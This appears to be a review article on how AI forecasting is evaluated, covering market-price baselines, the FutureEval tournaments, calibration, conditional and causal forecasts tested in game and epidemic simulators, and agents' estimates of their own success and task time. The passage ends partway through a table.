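Dominus compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, with the market in August 2026. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 had done significantly worse than the market and none had done significantly better. The test appears to use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price shown to the forecasters in the prompt. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the older price), so the test is somewhat harsh, and a few forecasters might pass it against the older price. In a separate comparison that does use the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored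 no better than they would have by submitting that price unchanged.

Without the correction, both Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention by coming top on largely the same questions.

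ForecastBench's own test models did much better on market questions when the prompt included the market price. Their median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than forecasting 50% on every question. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

A system can depend on the market without copying it outright. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) includes Cassi's explanation of its system, which compares each finished forecast with the market price and, if the two differ significantly, has a model review the forecast and possibly change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions and found that it matched the market but relied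 heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a forecast of 100% leaves no room for error, and their advantage over the market on this one decision was less than 0.01 in Brier score.

Deferring to a better-informed source can be good judgment, as when an agent that knows little about Philippine politics follows the market. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) treats deferral as a behaviour to test in its own right, and examines when an agent should search, reason, rely on historical data or defer to an outside estimate. An agent that follows the market on every question hasn't shown that it can tell when each approach is appropriate.

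Evaluators can test whether an agent adds information to the market price by looking at the questions where its forecast departs from that price. Under the Brier score, moving 10 percentage points away from the price improves the expected score only if the true probability is more than 5 points away in the same direction. An agent that judges its own knowledge well would depart far from the price where it knows something the market doesn't, and stay close otherwise. Hiding the price is a simpler test, but an agent with web access may find it anyway.

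### FutureEval

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid several of these problems. The human forecasters make new forecasts each season and can see and discuss each other's, but the bots can't see any of them. Metaculus also picks its team of ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer. This addresses the objection about many entries, because a bot that qualified by luck has no advantage in the comparison. A bot with web search might still find a prediction market on the same event.

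The comparison uses each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. The score for a question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome a probability 18% lower than the humans did, for instance 41% instead of 50%.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than that (p = 0.935).

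| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The table doesn't show further improvement by summer, since the change of about one point is well within the noise (p = 0.784). It also doesn't show steady improvement earlier, since the bots did worst in the season just before they nearly caught up.

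In July, Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals were winning "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but the spring analysis was not yet available.

Individual results favour people more than the team results do. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. A bot team can match a human team even when most of its members are weaker forecasters, because taking the median removes errors that the members don't share. But adding enough weaker bots lowers the team's score. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 against the professionals.

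In the spring results, the bots trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numeric ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest, provides similar evidence. AI agents held five of its top ten places in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete with them.

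### Calibration behind the scores

All these results are about accuracy, and two forecasters can tie on a leaderboard for different reasons. If half of a set of events happen, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a resolution of 0.09 has a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster whose forecasts are more informative, with a resolution of 0.11, gets the same score if its probabilities are typically off by 14 percentage points.

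A good Brier score rules out the worst miscalibration. The root mean square gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the observed frequencies can't exceed the square root of the score. A score of 0.08 limits that gap to about 28 percentage points, so the forecaster could still be quite overconfident.

A reliability diagram for each leading system would show how well calibrated it is, but ForecastBench and FutureEval report their results as overall scores. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't recalibrate its forecasts because current models are already broadly well calibrated. It gave no figures, and its system was then using o3 and GPT-5. When Metaculus recalibrated forecasts made by earlier bots in the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, about as much as a year of progress on ForecastBench. More recently, *CHAIN* (2026), a method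 for correcting miscalibrated event forecasts, improved calibration on eight datasets with several language models. Newer models may be more accurate without being better calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that right-or-wrong training rewards can improve accuracy while worsening calibration.

ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so anyone can draw a calibration diagram. Runs in which the model didn't see the market price are best for this, because a model that copies the market will have the market's calibration. Half of the market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the middle of the diagram will contain far fewer forecasts than the total. Dataset questions cover more of the range, but forecasts of the same quantity for several dates are correlated, so they belong in one group when the examiner calculates the error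 bars.

Another approach is to check an agent's reasoning for signs that it considered being wrong. The company FutureSearch did this in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, using BTF-2, its benchmark of past events. A model read the explanations that four agents had written for 1,367 forecasts and ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in each explanation. One of the habits is asking, before settling on a number, how the forecast could be wrong. It ranked in the top three in 37.8% of explanations by FutureSearch's own agent, the most accurate of the four, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

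In one of the company's examples, the agent gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary funding law, and Congress did pass it. The agent had also listed three ways the law could fail, starting with a shutdown lasting months.

FutureSearch says it doesn't know whether listing the strongest arguments on each side causes its agent's better forecasts. The agent's explanations have set sections for these arguments, so it may just be following a template. Metaculus's standard prompt likewise tells its bots to describe one scenario that leads to a no and another that leads to a yes, and following that instruction doesn't show that a bot has doubts of its own. FutureSearch could test the effect by running the same model with and without the set sections. It could also check whether the agent's forecasts move closer to 50% when it lists serious objections, and whether those are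 the questions it tends to get wrong.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of events might judge its own work poorly. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chances of solving open mathematical conjectures and then had it try. On 87 of them, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Still, its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71.

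## Testing conditional and causal forecasts

ForecastBench and FutureEval test forecasts of what will happen. Someone making a decision needs to know what would happen under each option, and doing well on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee skill at that. A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), is the probability of Y given the news that X has happened. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone deliberately brings about X and leaves everything else as it was.

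Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to explain the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if electing Democrats doesn't harm the economy, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and could then persist.

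A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be good or bad, and the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% if the economy was bad in 2026 and 20% if it was good. Four in five Democratic wins then follow a bad economy, so the conditional forecast of a bad 2027 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% after a Democratic win. After a Republican win it is 30%. The causal forecast is 45% for either winner, because the election has no effect on the economy in this example. A voter who used the conditional forecasts to decide how to vote would wrongly conclude that a Democratic win raises the chance of a bad economy by 30 percentage points.

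The forecasting researchers Alexander spoke to suggest building causal forecasts from more detailed conditional ones. In the example, an agent would forecast separately for a good and a bad 2026 economy, and in each case the election winner makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no background variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI. The method goes wrong if it leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, and the omission can't be detected from the forecasts alone. At least one company does something similar, but according to Alexander there are no studies of how well it works.

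### Why real events can't settle a causal question

After the election, only one of the two conditions has been met. If the Democrats won, an examiner can score the forecast conditional on a Democratic win, but the forecast conditional on a Republican win never resolves. (Prediction markets refund bets whose condition fails.) The effect of the election result is the difference between what happens under each winner, so nobody can observe it directly.

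Scoring a causal forecast against what actually happened is worse than not scoring it. In the example, a bad economy follows 60% of Democratic wins. An agent that correctly gives the causal answer of 45% therefore has an expected Brier score 0.0225 worse than one that says 60%, which is the correct conditional forecast. Randomised trials are the main exception, because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are rare for elections and wars.

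### Consistency checks

One way to test conditional forecasts without outcomes is to see whether an agent's answers fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules of this kind. The simplest is that an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The rule for conditionals is

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

If an agent gives A a 50% chance, and gives B a 40% chance if A happens, it must give A and B together a 20% chance. If it says 30%, at least one of the three answers is wrong, whatever happens later.

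To measure the size of a contradiction, Paleka and colleagues imagine someone betting against the agent. The agent's forecasts are the opening prices. A bettor who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and bets on "B given A" are void if A doesn't happen. The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in every possible outcome. For the conditional rule, let c be P(A) × P(B given A) and let j be the agent's answer for both events together. Then

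profit = −2 ln(√(cj) + √((1 − c)(1 − j))),

which is zero only when c = j. With c = 0.2 and j = 0.3, the profit is 0.013. The bettor secures it by moving the three forecasts to about 53%, 47% and 25%, which do fit together. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, roughly what an agent would lose by giving two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. The measure is stricter near the ends of the scale. Giving an event 89% and its opposite 1% is also an error of 10 points, but it costs 0.057.

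OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the conditional check on 41% of the question sets built from forecasting sites and 66% of those built from news articles. Across the forecasters in the study, inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 such correlations in the paper, from about a dozen forecasters built on eight models, so it is limited evidence that the check can replace waiting for outcomes. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship also arises because better models do better on both measures, although error rates on a general-knowledge test tracked the Brier scores less closely (0.55 and 0.38).

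A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. One that treats all events as independent coin flips gives 50% to each event, 50% to each conditional and 25% to any two events together. These forecasts satisfy the conditional rule perfectly but use no information about the events. Paleka and colleagues also tried making GPT-4o-mini more consistent by replacing its forecasts with the bettor's corrected ones. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

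The checks are also weak at catching the confusion in the election example. An agent that gave the causal answer of 45% to the conditional question would imply a 22.5% chance of a Democratic win followed by a bad economy, instead of the correct 30%. If the agent also gave 30% when asked for the probability of both events, the bettor's profit would be 0.007, which is low enough to pass. No check on conditional forecasts can show whether 45% is the right causal answer.

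### Worlds that can run twice

In 2017 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed having forecasters read reports of computer-played games of *Civilization* and scoring their counterfactual forecasts by rerunning the games. The Forecasting Research Institute has since built such a test for language models and described it in two papers.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, sign treaties and fight wars. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast later turns, such as how many cities a civilization would have at turn 240. The game then continued once, hidden from the models, to provide the answers. The nine models in the main comparison made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the report doesn't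 explain their forecasting errors.

The program can also create paired worlds by copying a saved game, changing exactly one thing and playing on. In the June tests it switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models had a positive average "intervention gain" on both changes, between 0.013 and 0.062, but a control with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that forecasts can respond to a change and still be poor. Conditional wording that described no real change left the model's Brier score almost the same (0.165, against 0.169 for ordinary wording), so the wording alone wasn't affecting its forecasts. With the real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

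Two copies of a game also diverge by chance, so an examiner who continues each copy only once can't tell luck from the effect of the change. Lee and colleagues call these results demonstrations. The second *ForecastBench-Sim* paper, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (November 2026), accounts for luck by replaying each paused world many times with different random numbers. In the FreeCiv part, they paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210. If a war breaks out in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its probability was about 30%. The standard error of such an estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

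Knowing the true probability q makes scoring much less noisy. A forecast f gets an excess Brier score of (f − q)², which is the expected Brier score minus the part due to chance. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 50% has an excess score of 0.01, whatever the outcome.

Lee and colleagues divided the yes-or-no questions by their true probability. Mid-range questions have a q between 5% and 95%, and rare-event questions have a q above zero but no higher than 5%. They sorted the questions before collecting any forecasts, because an examiner who picks out rare events that did happen will reward forecasters who exaggerate. For rare events they use excess bits, the logarithmic counterpart of the excess Brier score:

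q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 5% costs 0.04 bits and a forecast of 20% costs 0.26.

### Ordinary questions

The second simulator is Micropolis, the open-source release of the original *SimCity*. Lee and colleagues let 15 of its built-in cities run with no mayor, paused each after 20 and 30 game years, and asked about the next three to ten years. The questions included whether a plane would crash, a nuclear plant would melt down, or the population would reach a new high. Of the 3,000 questions, 983 were mid-range and 940 were about rare events.

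The same 24 models, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable, made forecasts in both worlds, mostly with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The table compares the best of them with two simple rules, the base rate and the constant. The base rate is the average true probability of the same question in the other cities or games. The constant is 50% for mid-range questions and 5% for rare events. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

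| Questions | Best model | Base rate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, mid-range (excess Brier) | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.120 |
| FreeCiv, mid-range (excess Brier) | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| City, rare events (excess bits) | 0.048 | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| FreeCiv, rare events (excess bits) | 0.151 | 0.268 | 0.030 |

In the city simulator, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate on mid-range questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with forecasts typically 21 points from the truth. In FreeCiv, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

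Both simple rules had an advantage in this comparison. The FreeCiv set contains equal numbers of questions from each band of probability, which favors a constant 50%, and the base rate draws on how other games turned out, which the models weren't told. Across all the FreeCiv yes-or-no questions, nine models beat 50%. Still, their mid-range forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities. They did better on whether one civilization would be ahead of another (0.48) than on whether something would happen or reach a given level, where their forecasts averaged more than 20 points too low. In a small trial of more reasoning with seven models, five improved slightly, but all seven still did worse than a constant 50%.

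Every model overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city simulator, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. Part of this error depends on how many questions each prompt contains. In a trial with eight models, the average loss was 0.24 bits with one question per prompt and 0.10 with fifty. The prompt gave 0.65 and 0.03 as sample answers, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to a quarter of the questions it received one at a time. Dropping every such answer lowered the one-question loss only to 0.21, so copying explains a small part of the difference.

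A model can also score well on rare events by giving low probabilities to everything. Of the 24 models tested on FreeCiv, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare events and 22nd on mid-range questions, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on rare events and first on mid-range questions. Across all the models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.70. An examiner who tested only rare events would learn little about the models' judgment.

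### Conditional questions

For the conditional questions in FreeCiv, a model first made an ordinary forecast. It then received one fact about turns 61 to 90 and answered again. One question was whether Ghana and the Sammarinese would reach a cease-fire or armistice by turn 120, and the fact was that a third civilization, the Rhenish, had gained at least four cities. To find the true conditional probability, Lee and colleagues counted only the continuations in which the fact held, and required at least 100 of them. There were 400 pairs of question and fact.

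Giving the models a fact did not improve their forecasts on average. Their excess Brier score afterwards was 0.119, which was 0.002 worse than if they had kept their first answer, and only seven of the 24 models improved. But where the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

The models moved their forecasts too far, by 18 points on average when the true probabilities moved by 7. Asking again with no new information moved forecasts by less than 3 points, so random variation between answers doesn't fully explain the movement. Updating harmed the forecasts most when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, for instance when a civilization had lost three cities and the question was about its number of cities later on. On these questions, 23 of the 24 models did worse after updating. Most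 civilizations grow strongly after turn 60, so perhaps the models read too much into an early loss.

How much a fact improves a model's forecast is a poor measure of conditional reasoning, however, because it also depends on the first forecast. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, a fact raises that to 55%, and a model moves from 30% to 50%. The model has moved four times as far as it should have, but its excess score falls from 0.0625 to 0.0025 because it started too low. Most of the error in this test comes from inaccurate first forecasts. A forecaster that knew the true probability before the fact and then ignored the fact would score 0.015, while the best model, o3, scored 0.089. In 174 of the 400 pairs, the fact shifted the true probability by less than 3 percentage points, so much of the set barely tests conditional reasoning. The test would measure conditional reasoning better if the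 facts had larger effects and the examiner supplied the first forecast.

Alexander reports that the institute had tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that models did "significantly worse" on them than on ordinary questions, as if they hadn't fully understood the concept. The new results don't suggest that kind of misunderstanding, because a model that didn't understand conditionals wouldn't adjust its forecasts in the right direction nine times in ten. But they don't show that the problem has gone, because Alexander gives no figures for the earlier test, and the FreeCiv conditional questions have a different mix of probabilities from the ordinary ones, so their average scores aren't comparable. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think models are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. They are preparing a benchmark that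 should measure this better.

### Causal questions

For its causal questions, the November paper switches from FreeCiv to Starsim, an epidemic simulator. Each of the four simulated worlds has 5,000 people, and the disease spreads at a different speed in each world. The model receives a report on the first 20 days and forecasts how many more people will catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. Some prompts add that on day 21 a quarter, half or 90% of the population will receive a vaccine that cuts the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. Lee and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same saved state at day 20 with each level of vaccination. In the slowest epidemic, the median number of new infections by day 40 was 1,669 with no vaccine, 863 with a quarter of people vaccinated, 388 with half and 55 with 90%.

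The models took the vaccine into account. Of the 23 that answered every question, 22 did better than if they had reused their own no-vaccine forecasts. More capable models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, was 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the conditional questions in FreeCiv and 0.18 for the mid-range ones. The average excess error, measured with the CRPS, was 153 people at day 40 and 191 at day 60. It was smallest when 90% of people were vaccinated, because few infections were left to predict.

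These figures don't mean that models are better at causal forecasts than at conditional ones. The epidemic follows textbook equations, and the report gives their inputs. A forecast calculated from those equations came within 12% of the true median on every no-vaccine question and beat 17 of the 24 models. Lee and colleagues dropped another set of epidemic questions, about which of two regions would have more cases, from the main results because a trivial rule solved it. The region already ahead always stayed ahead unless 90% of its people were vaccinated, and then it always fell behind.

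The scores also mix two skills, predicting the epidemic and predicting the effect of the vaccine. In the slowest epidemic, vaccinating a quarter of the population led to 806 fewer infections by day 40. A model that forecast 1,300 infections without the vaccine and 500 with it would get the effect almost exactly right but score poorly on both questions. An examiner interested in the effect should score the difference between the two forecasts.

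More importantly, the epidemic test lacks the trap in the election example, because the report announces the vaccination and no hidden cause connects it with the course of the disease. To test whether a model can tell causal from conditional questions, an examiner must ask both about the same event. In FreeCiv, for example, civilizations that become republics on their own may already be more advanced than those that don't. An examiner could ask how such a civilization will do if it turns out to have become a republic, and how it will do if the program forces the change at turn 60. The replays would supply the true answers to both questions, and a model that understood the difference would give different forecasts. The two papers have the tools to do this, but so far they have tested conditional facts and deliberate changes separately.

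### From games to real events

Alexander defends the use of games by arguing that, although the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in games and the real world. That is a reasonable hope, but the evidence so far is barely relevant to it because it concerns ordinary forecasting.

Lee and colleagues combined each model's results from the three simulators into one score and compared it with three real-world leaderboards. The rankings agreed closely with Metaculus's FutureEval (a correlation of 0.90 over 18 models) and with Prophet Arena, which uses prediction-market questions (0.86 over nine models). They agreed much less with the institute's own ForecastBench (0.37 over 17 models). Because capable models tend to do well on everything, the comparison was repeated with an adjustment for general ability, as measured by the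 Epoch index. The correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three 95% intervals included zero. The simulations may measure some forecasting skill beyond general ability, but these samples are too small to show it.

Lee and colleagues also looked for an error that appears in both settings. Results should exceed a model's stated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, 150 turns ahead, they exceeded it 56% of the time. On records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, they exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks, and all 28 models tested had the problem. The match is less impressive than it looks because the measles set includes only fairly large outbreaks, with starting points chosen before the peak, so the numbers were bound to rise by more than in a typical season. The researchers also found the pattern while exploring the data, after their first idea, about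 lower percentiles, had failed.

Forecasting accuracy in games may differ from accuracy in the real world. The opponents in FreeCiv follow fixed rules, whereas real governments and companies adapt. The true probabilities depend on the complete saved game, but the models see only a summary, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues also gave the models 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Models that knew more about the game made better mid-range forecasts, even after the researchers adjusted for general capability (a correlation of 0.59). A model could therefore do well in the city simulator because it knows *SimCity*, which wouldn't help it forecast the effects of a real tax.

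Randomised trials would allow a more direct test. An examiner could ask the same models to forecast the results of completed trials before the results are published, then check whether the models that did best with Starsim's vaccine also do best with real treatments.

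## Asking an agent whether it will succeed

An agent's forecast of its own success is easier to score than a causal forecast, because the examiner can have the agent do the task and mark the result. The examiner asks for a probability of success before each task, then compares the forecasts with the results over many tasks.

Users need estimates that discriminate between success and failure, whether they are deciding to decline a task, stop a run early or choose which results to review. If they use a fixed threshold, such as accepting everything above 90%, they also need the estimates to be calibrated.

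### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. A patch counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests. The table gives 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper states them.

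| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
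| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

All three models were far too optimistic. The Brier scores for these nine sets of estimates run from 0.26 to 0.77, so every set scored worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have.

The evidence for discrimination is weak. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are wide, and only one of the seven in the table lies entirely above 0.5.

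For all three models, the estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews afterwards, although the reviewers could read the finished patch. No single difference is statistically significant, and all three would be in the same direction by chance one time in four. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the model gave itself a 45% chance of success, because the patch depended on an exact name inside Chromium that it couldn't look up. The reviewer thought the logic seemed sound and gave the patch 82%, but it failed.

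Asking several models before the work began would not have helped much. All three agreed on whether success was more likely than not for 87% of the tasks, but their shared prediction was right for only 13% of those tasks.

### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also showed the models partial records of each attempt. The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

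| Share of steps seen | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. These drops did little to identify failing attempts, because average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in attempts that failed, so a user who stopped its runs after a large drop would have been slightly more likely to stop a successful run than a failed one.

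Claude's results also show that average overconfidence can reveal little about how well an agent judges its work. Claude was overconfident by 31 points after a quarter of the steps and underconfident by 10 points after three quarters. An examiner who asked only once, a little past halfway, could have found an average estimate close to the true success rate and concluded that Claude judged its work well, even though its AUROC at that stage was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

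### Asking for bugs

In the third kind of review, Kaddour and colleagues told the model to find and report problems before giving a probability. Another failed patch added a missing field to a library catalogue in a single line. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later step would drop the field again, and gave it 25%.

Bug-hunting review lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. If a user had accepted every patch with an estimate of 70% or more, ordinary review would have let through 72% of the failing patches across the three models, and bug-hunting review would have let through 45%. Bug-hunting review cost about 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for ordinary review.

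When most patches fail, though, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has learned nothing about any particular patch. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed. They would fall equally if the reviewer had only become less confident in general, but further for the failed patches if it had become better at telling which ones would fail.

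| Average drop in the estimate | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

Bug-hunting only lowered GPT's estimates of success. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews reduced the ECE to 0.01, far below what bug-hunting achieved. The researchers probably fitted this correction to the same 100 tasks they tested it on, because chance alone would usually produce a larger ECE on new tasks. Even so, GPT's bug-hunting added nothing that a simple correction couldn't. Gemini and Claude do seem to have found real faults, but the differences between their two columns could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

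### Trends across model families

Barkan and colleagues used larger samples. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

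More capable models were not generally better at predicting whether they would succeed. Only the Claude family showed a trend. Its overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and its AUROC appeared to rise. But its AUROC started low, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues also tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations on the longer software repairs, from SWE-bench Verified. For most configurations, the estimates made after each tool call did not improve as the agent learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

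Discrimination changed differently in the two families as the agents worked. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC in the early steps. They then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they were failing, and their AUROC fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they went. Each agent gave a final estimate after submitting its work, and in four of the ten configurations this estimate discriminated significantly better than the one after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models also recovered when they reviewed their submissions. Seeing the finished work therefore doesn't always make a model a worse judge, although the smaller study might suggest that it does.

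Confidence during the work also rose for Claude Sonnet in one study but fell for Claude Opus in the other. The most likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy of the model to read an unfinished attempt and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so only a direct comparison could confirm this.

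The four reasoning configurations did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and discrimination. GPT-5.1's final estimates discriminated significantly better than its first ones with reasoning off, but not with medium reasoning.

### Newer models forecasting their scores

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task. They could test their work on practice cases but were scored on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. Every model attempted every task eight times.

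Afterwards, each model read the log of each of its attempts and forecast the score. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points on average (95% interval 18 to 25). They also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time. The score fell within the range in 55% of attempts, below it in 44%, and almost never above it.

Most of this error came from overestimating how well the solutions would work on new cases. The solutions scored about 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the practice cases, but the models forecast a drop of only 5.5 points. The worst forecasts were on two tasks where the solution had to work on machines or regions absent from the practice data. The models forecast scores of 75 to 82 on these tasks, and the actual scores were 24 to 33.

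The forecasts did contain information about which attempts were better. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight gives 41% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect hindsight would give. Picking by the score on the practice cases gives 50% on the same attempts. The models' forecasts therefore had no visible advantage over the practice score, which the examiner could calculate without asking the models.

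More checking may not help, because these agents already checked a great deal. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two of the tasks another hour, and told the agents in some of them to test each change and keep the old version unless the new one was better. Agents given this instruction were more cautious, resubmitting their work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% without it, but their scores didn't improve. Repeating a check on the practice cases can't reveal a failure that only occurs on other cases.

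### Forecasts of time and cost

A user deciding whether to start an agent may also want to know how long it will take and what it will cost. The agent's forecasts of both are easy to score because the computer records the actual time and cost.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research, then timed their runs without a time limit. It measured error as a factor, so a forecast of 10 minutes is off by a factor of 2 whether the run takes 5 minutes or 20.

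| | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | factor of 3.8 |
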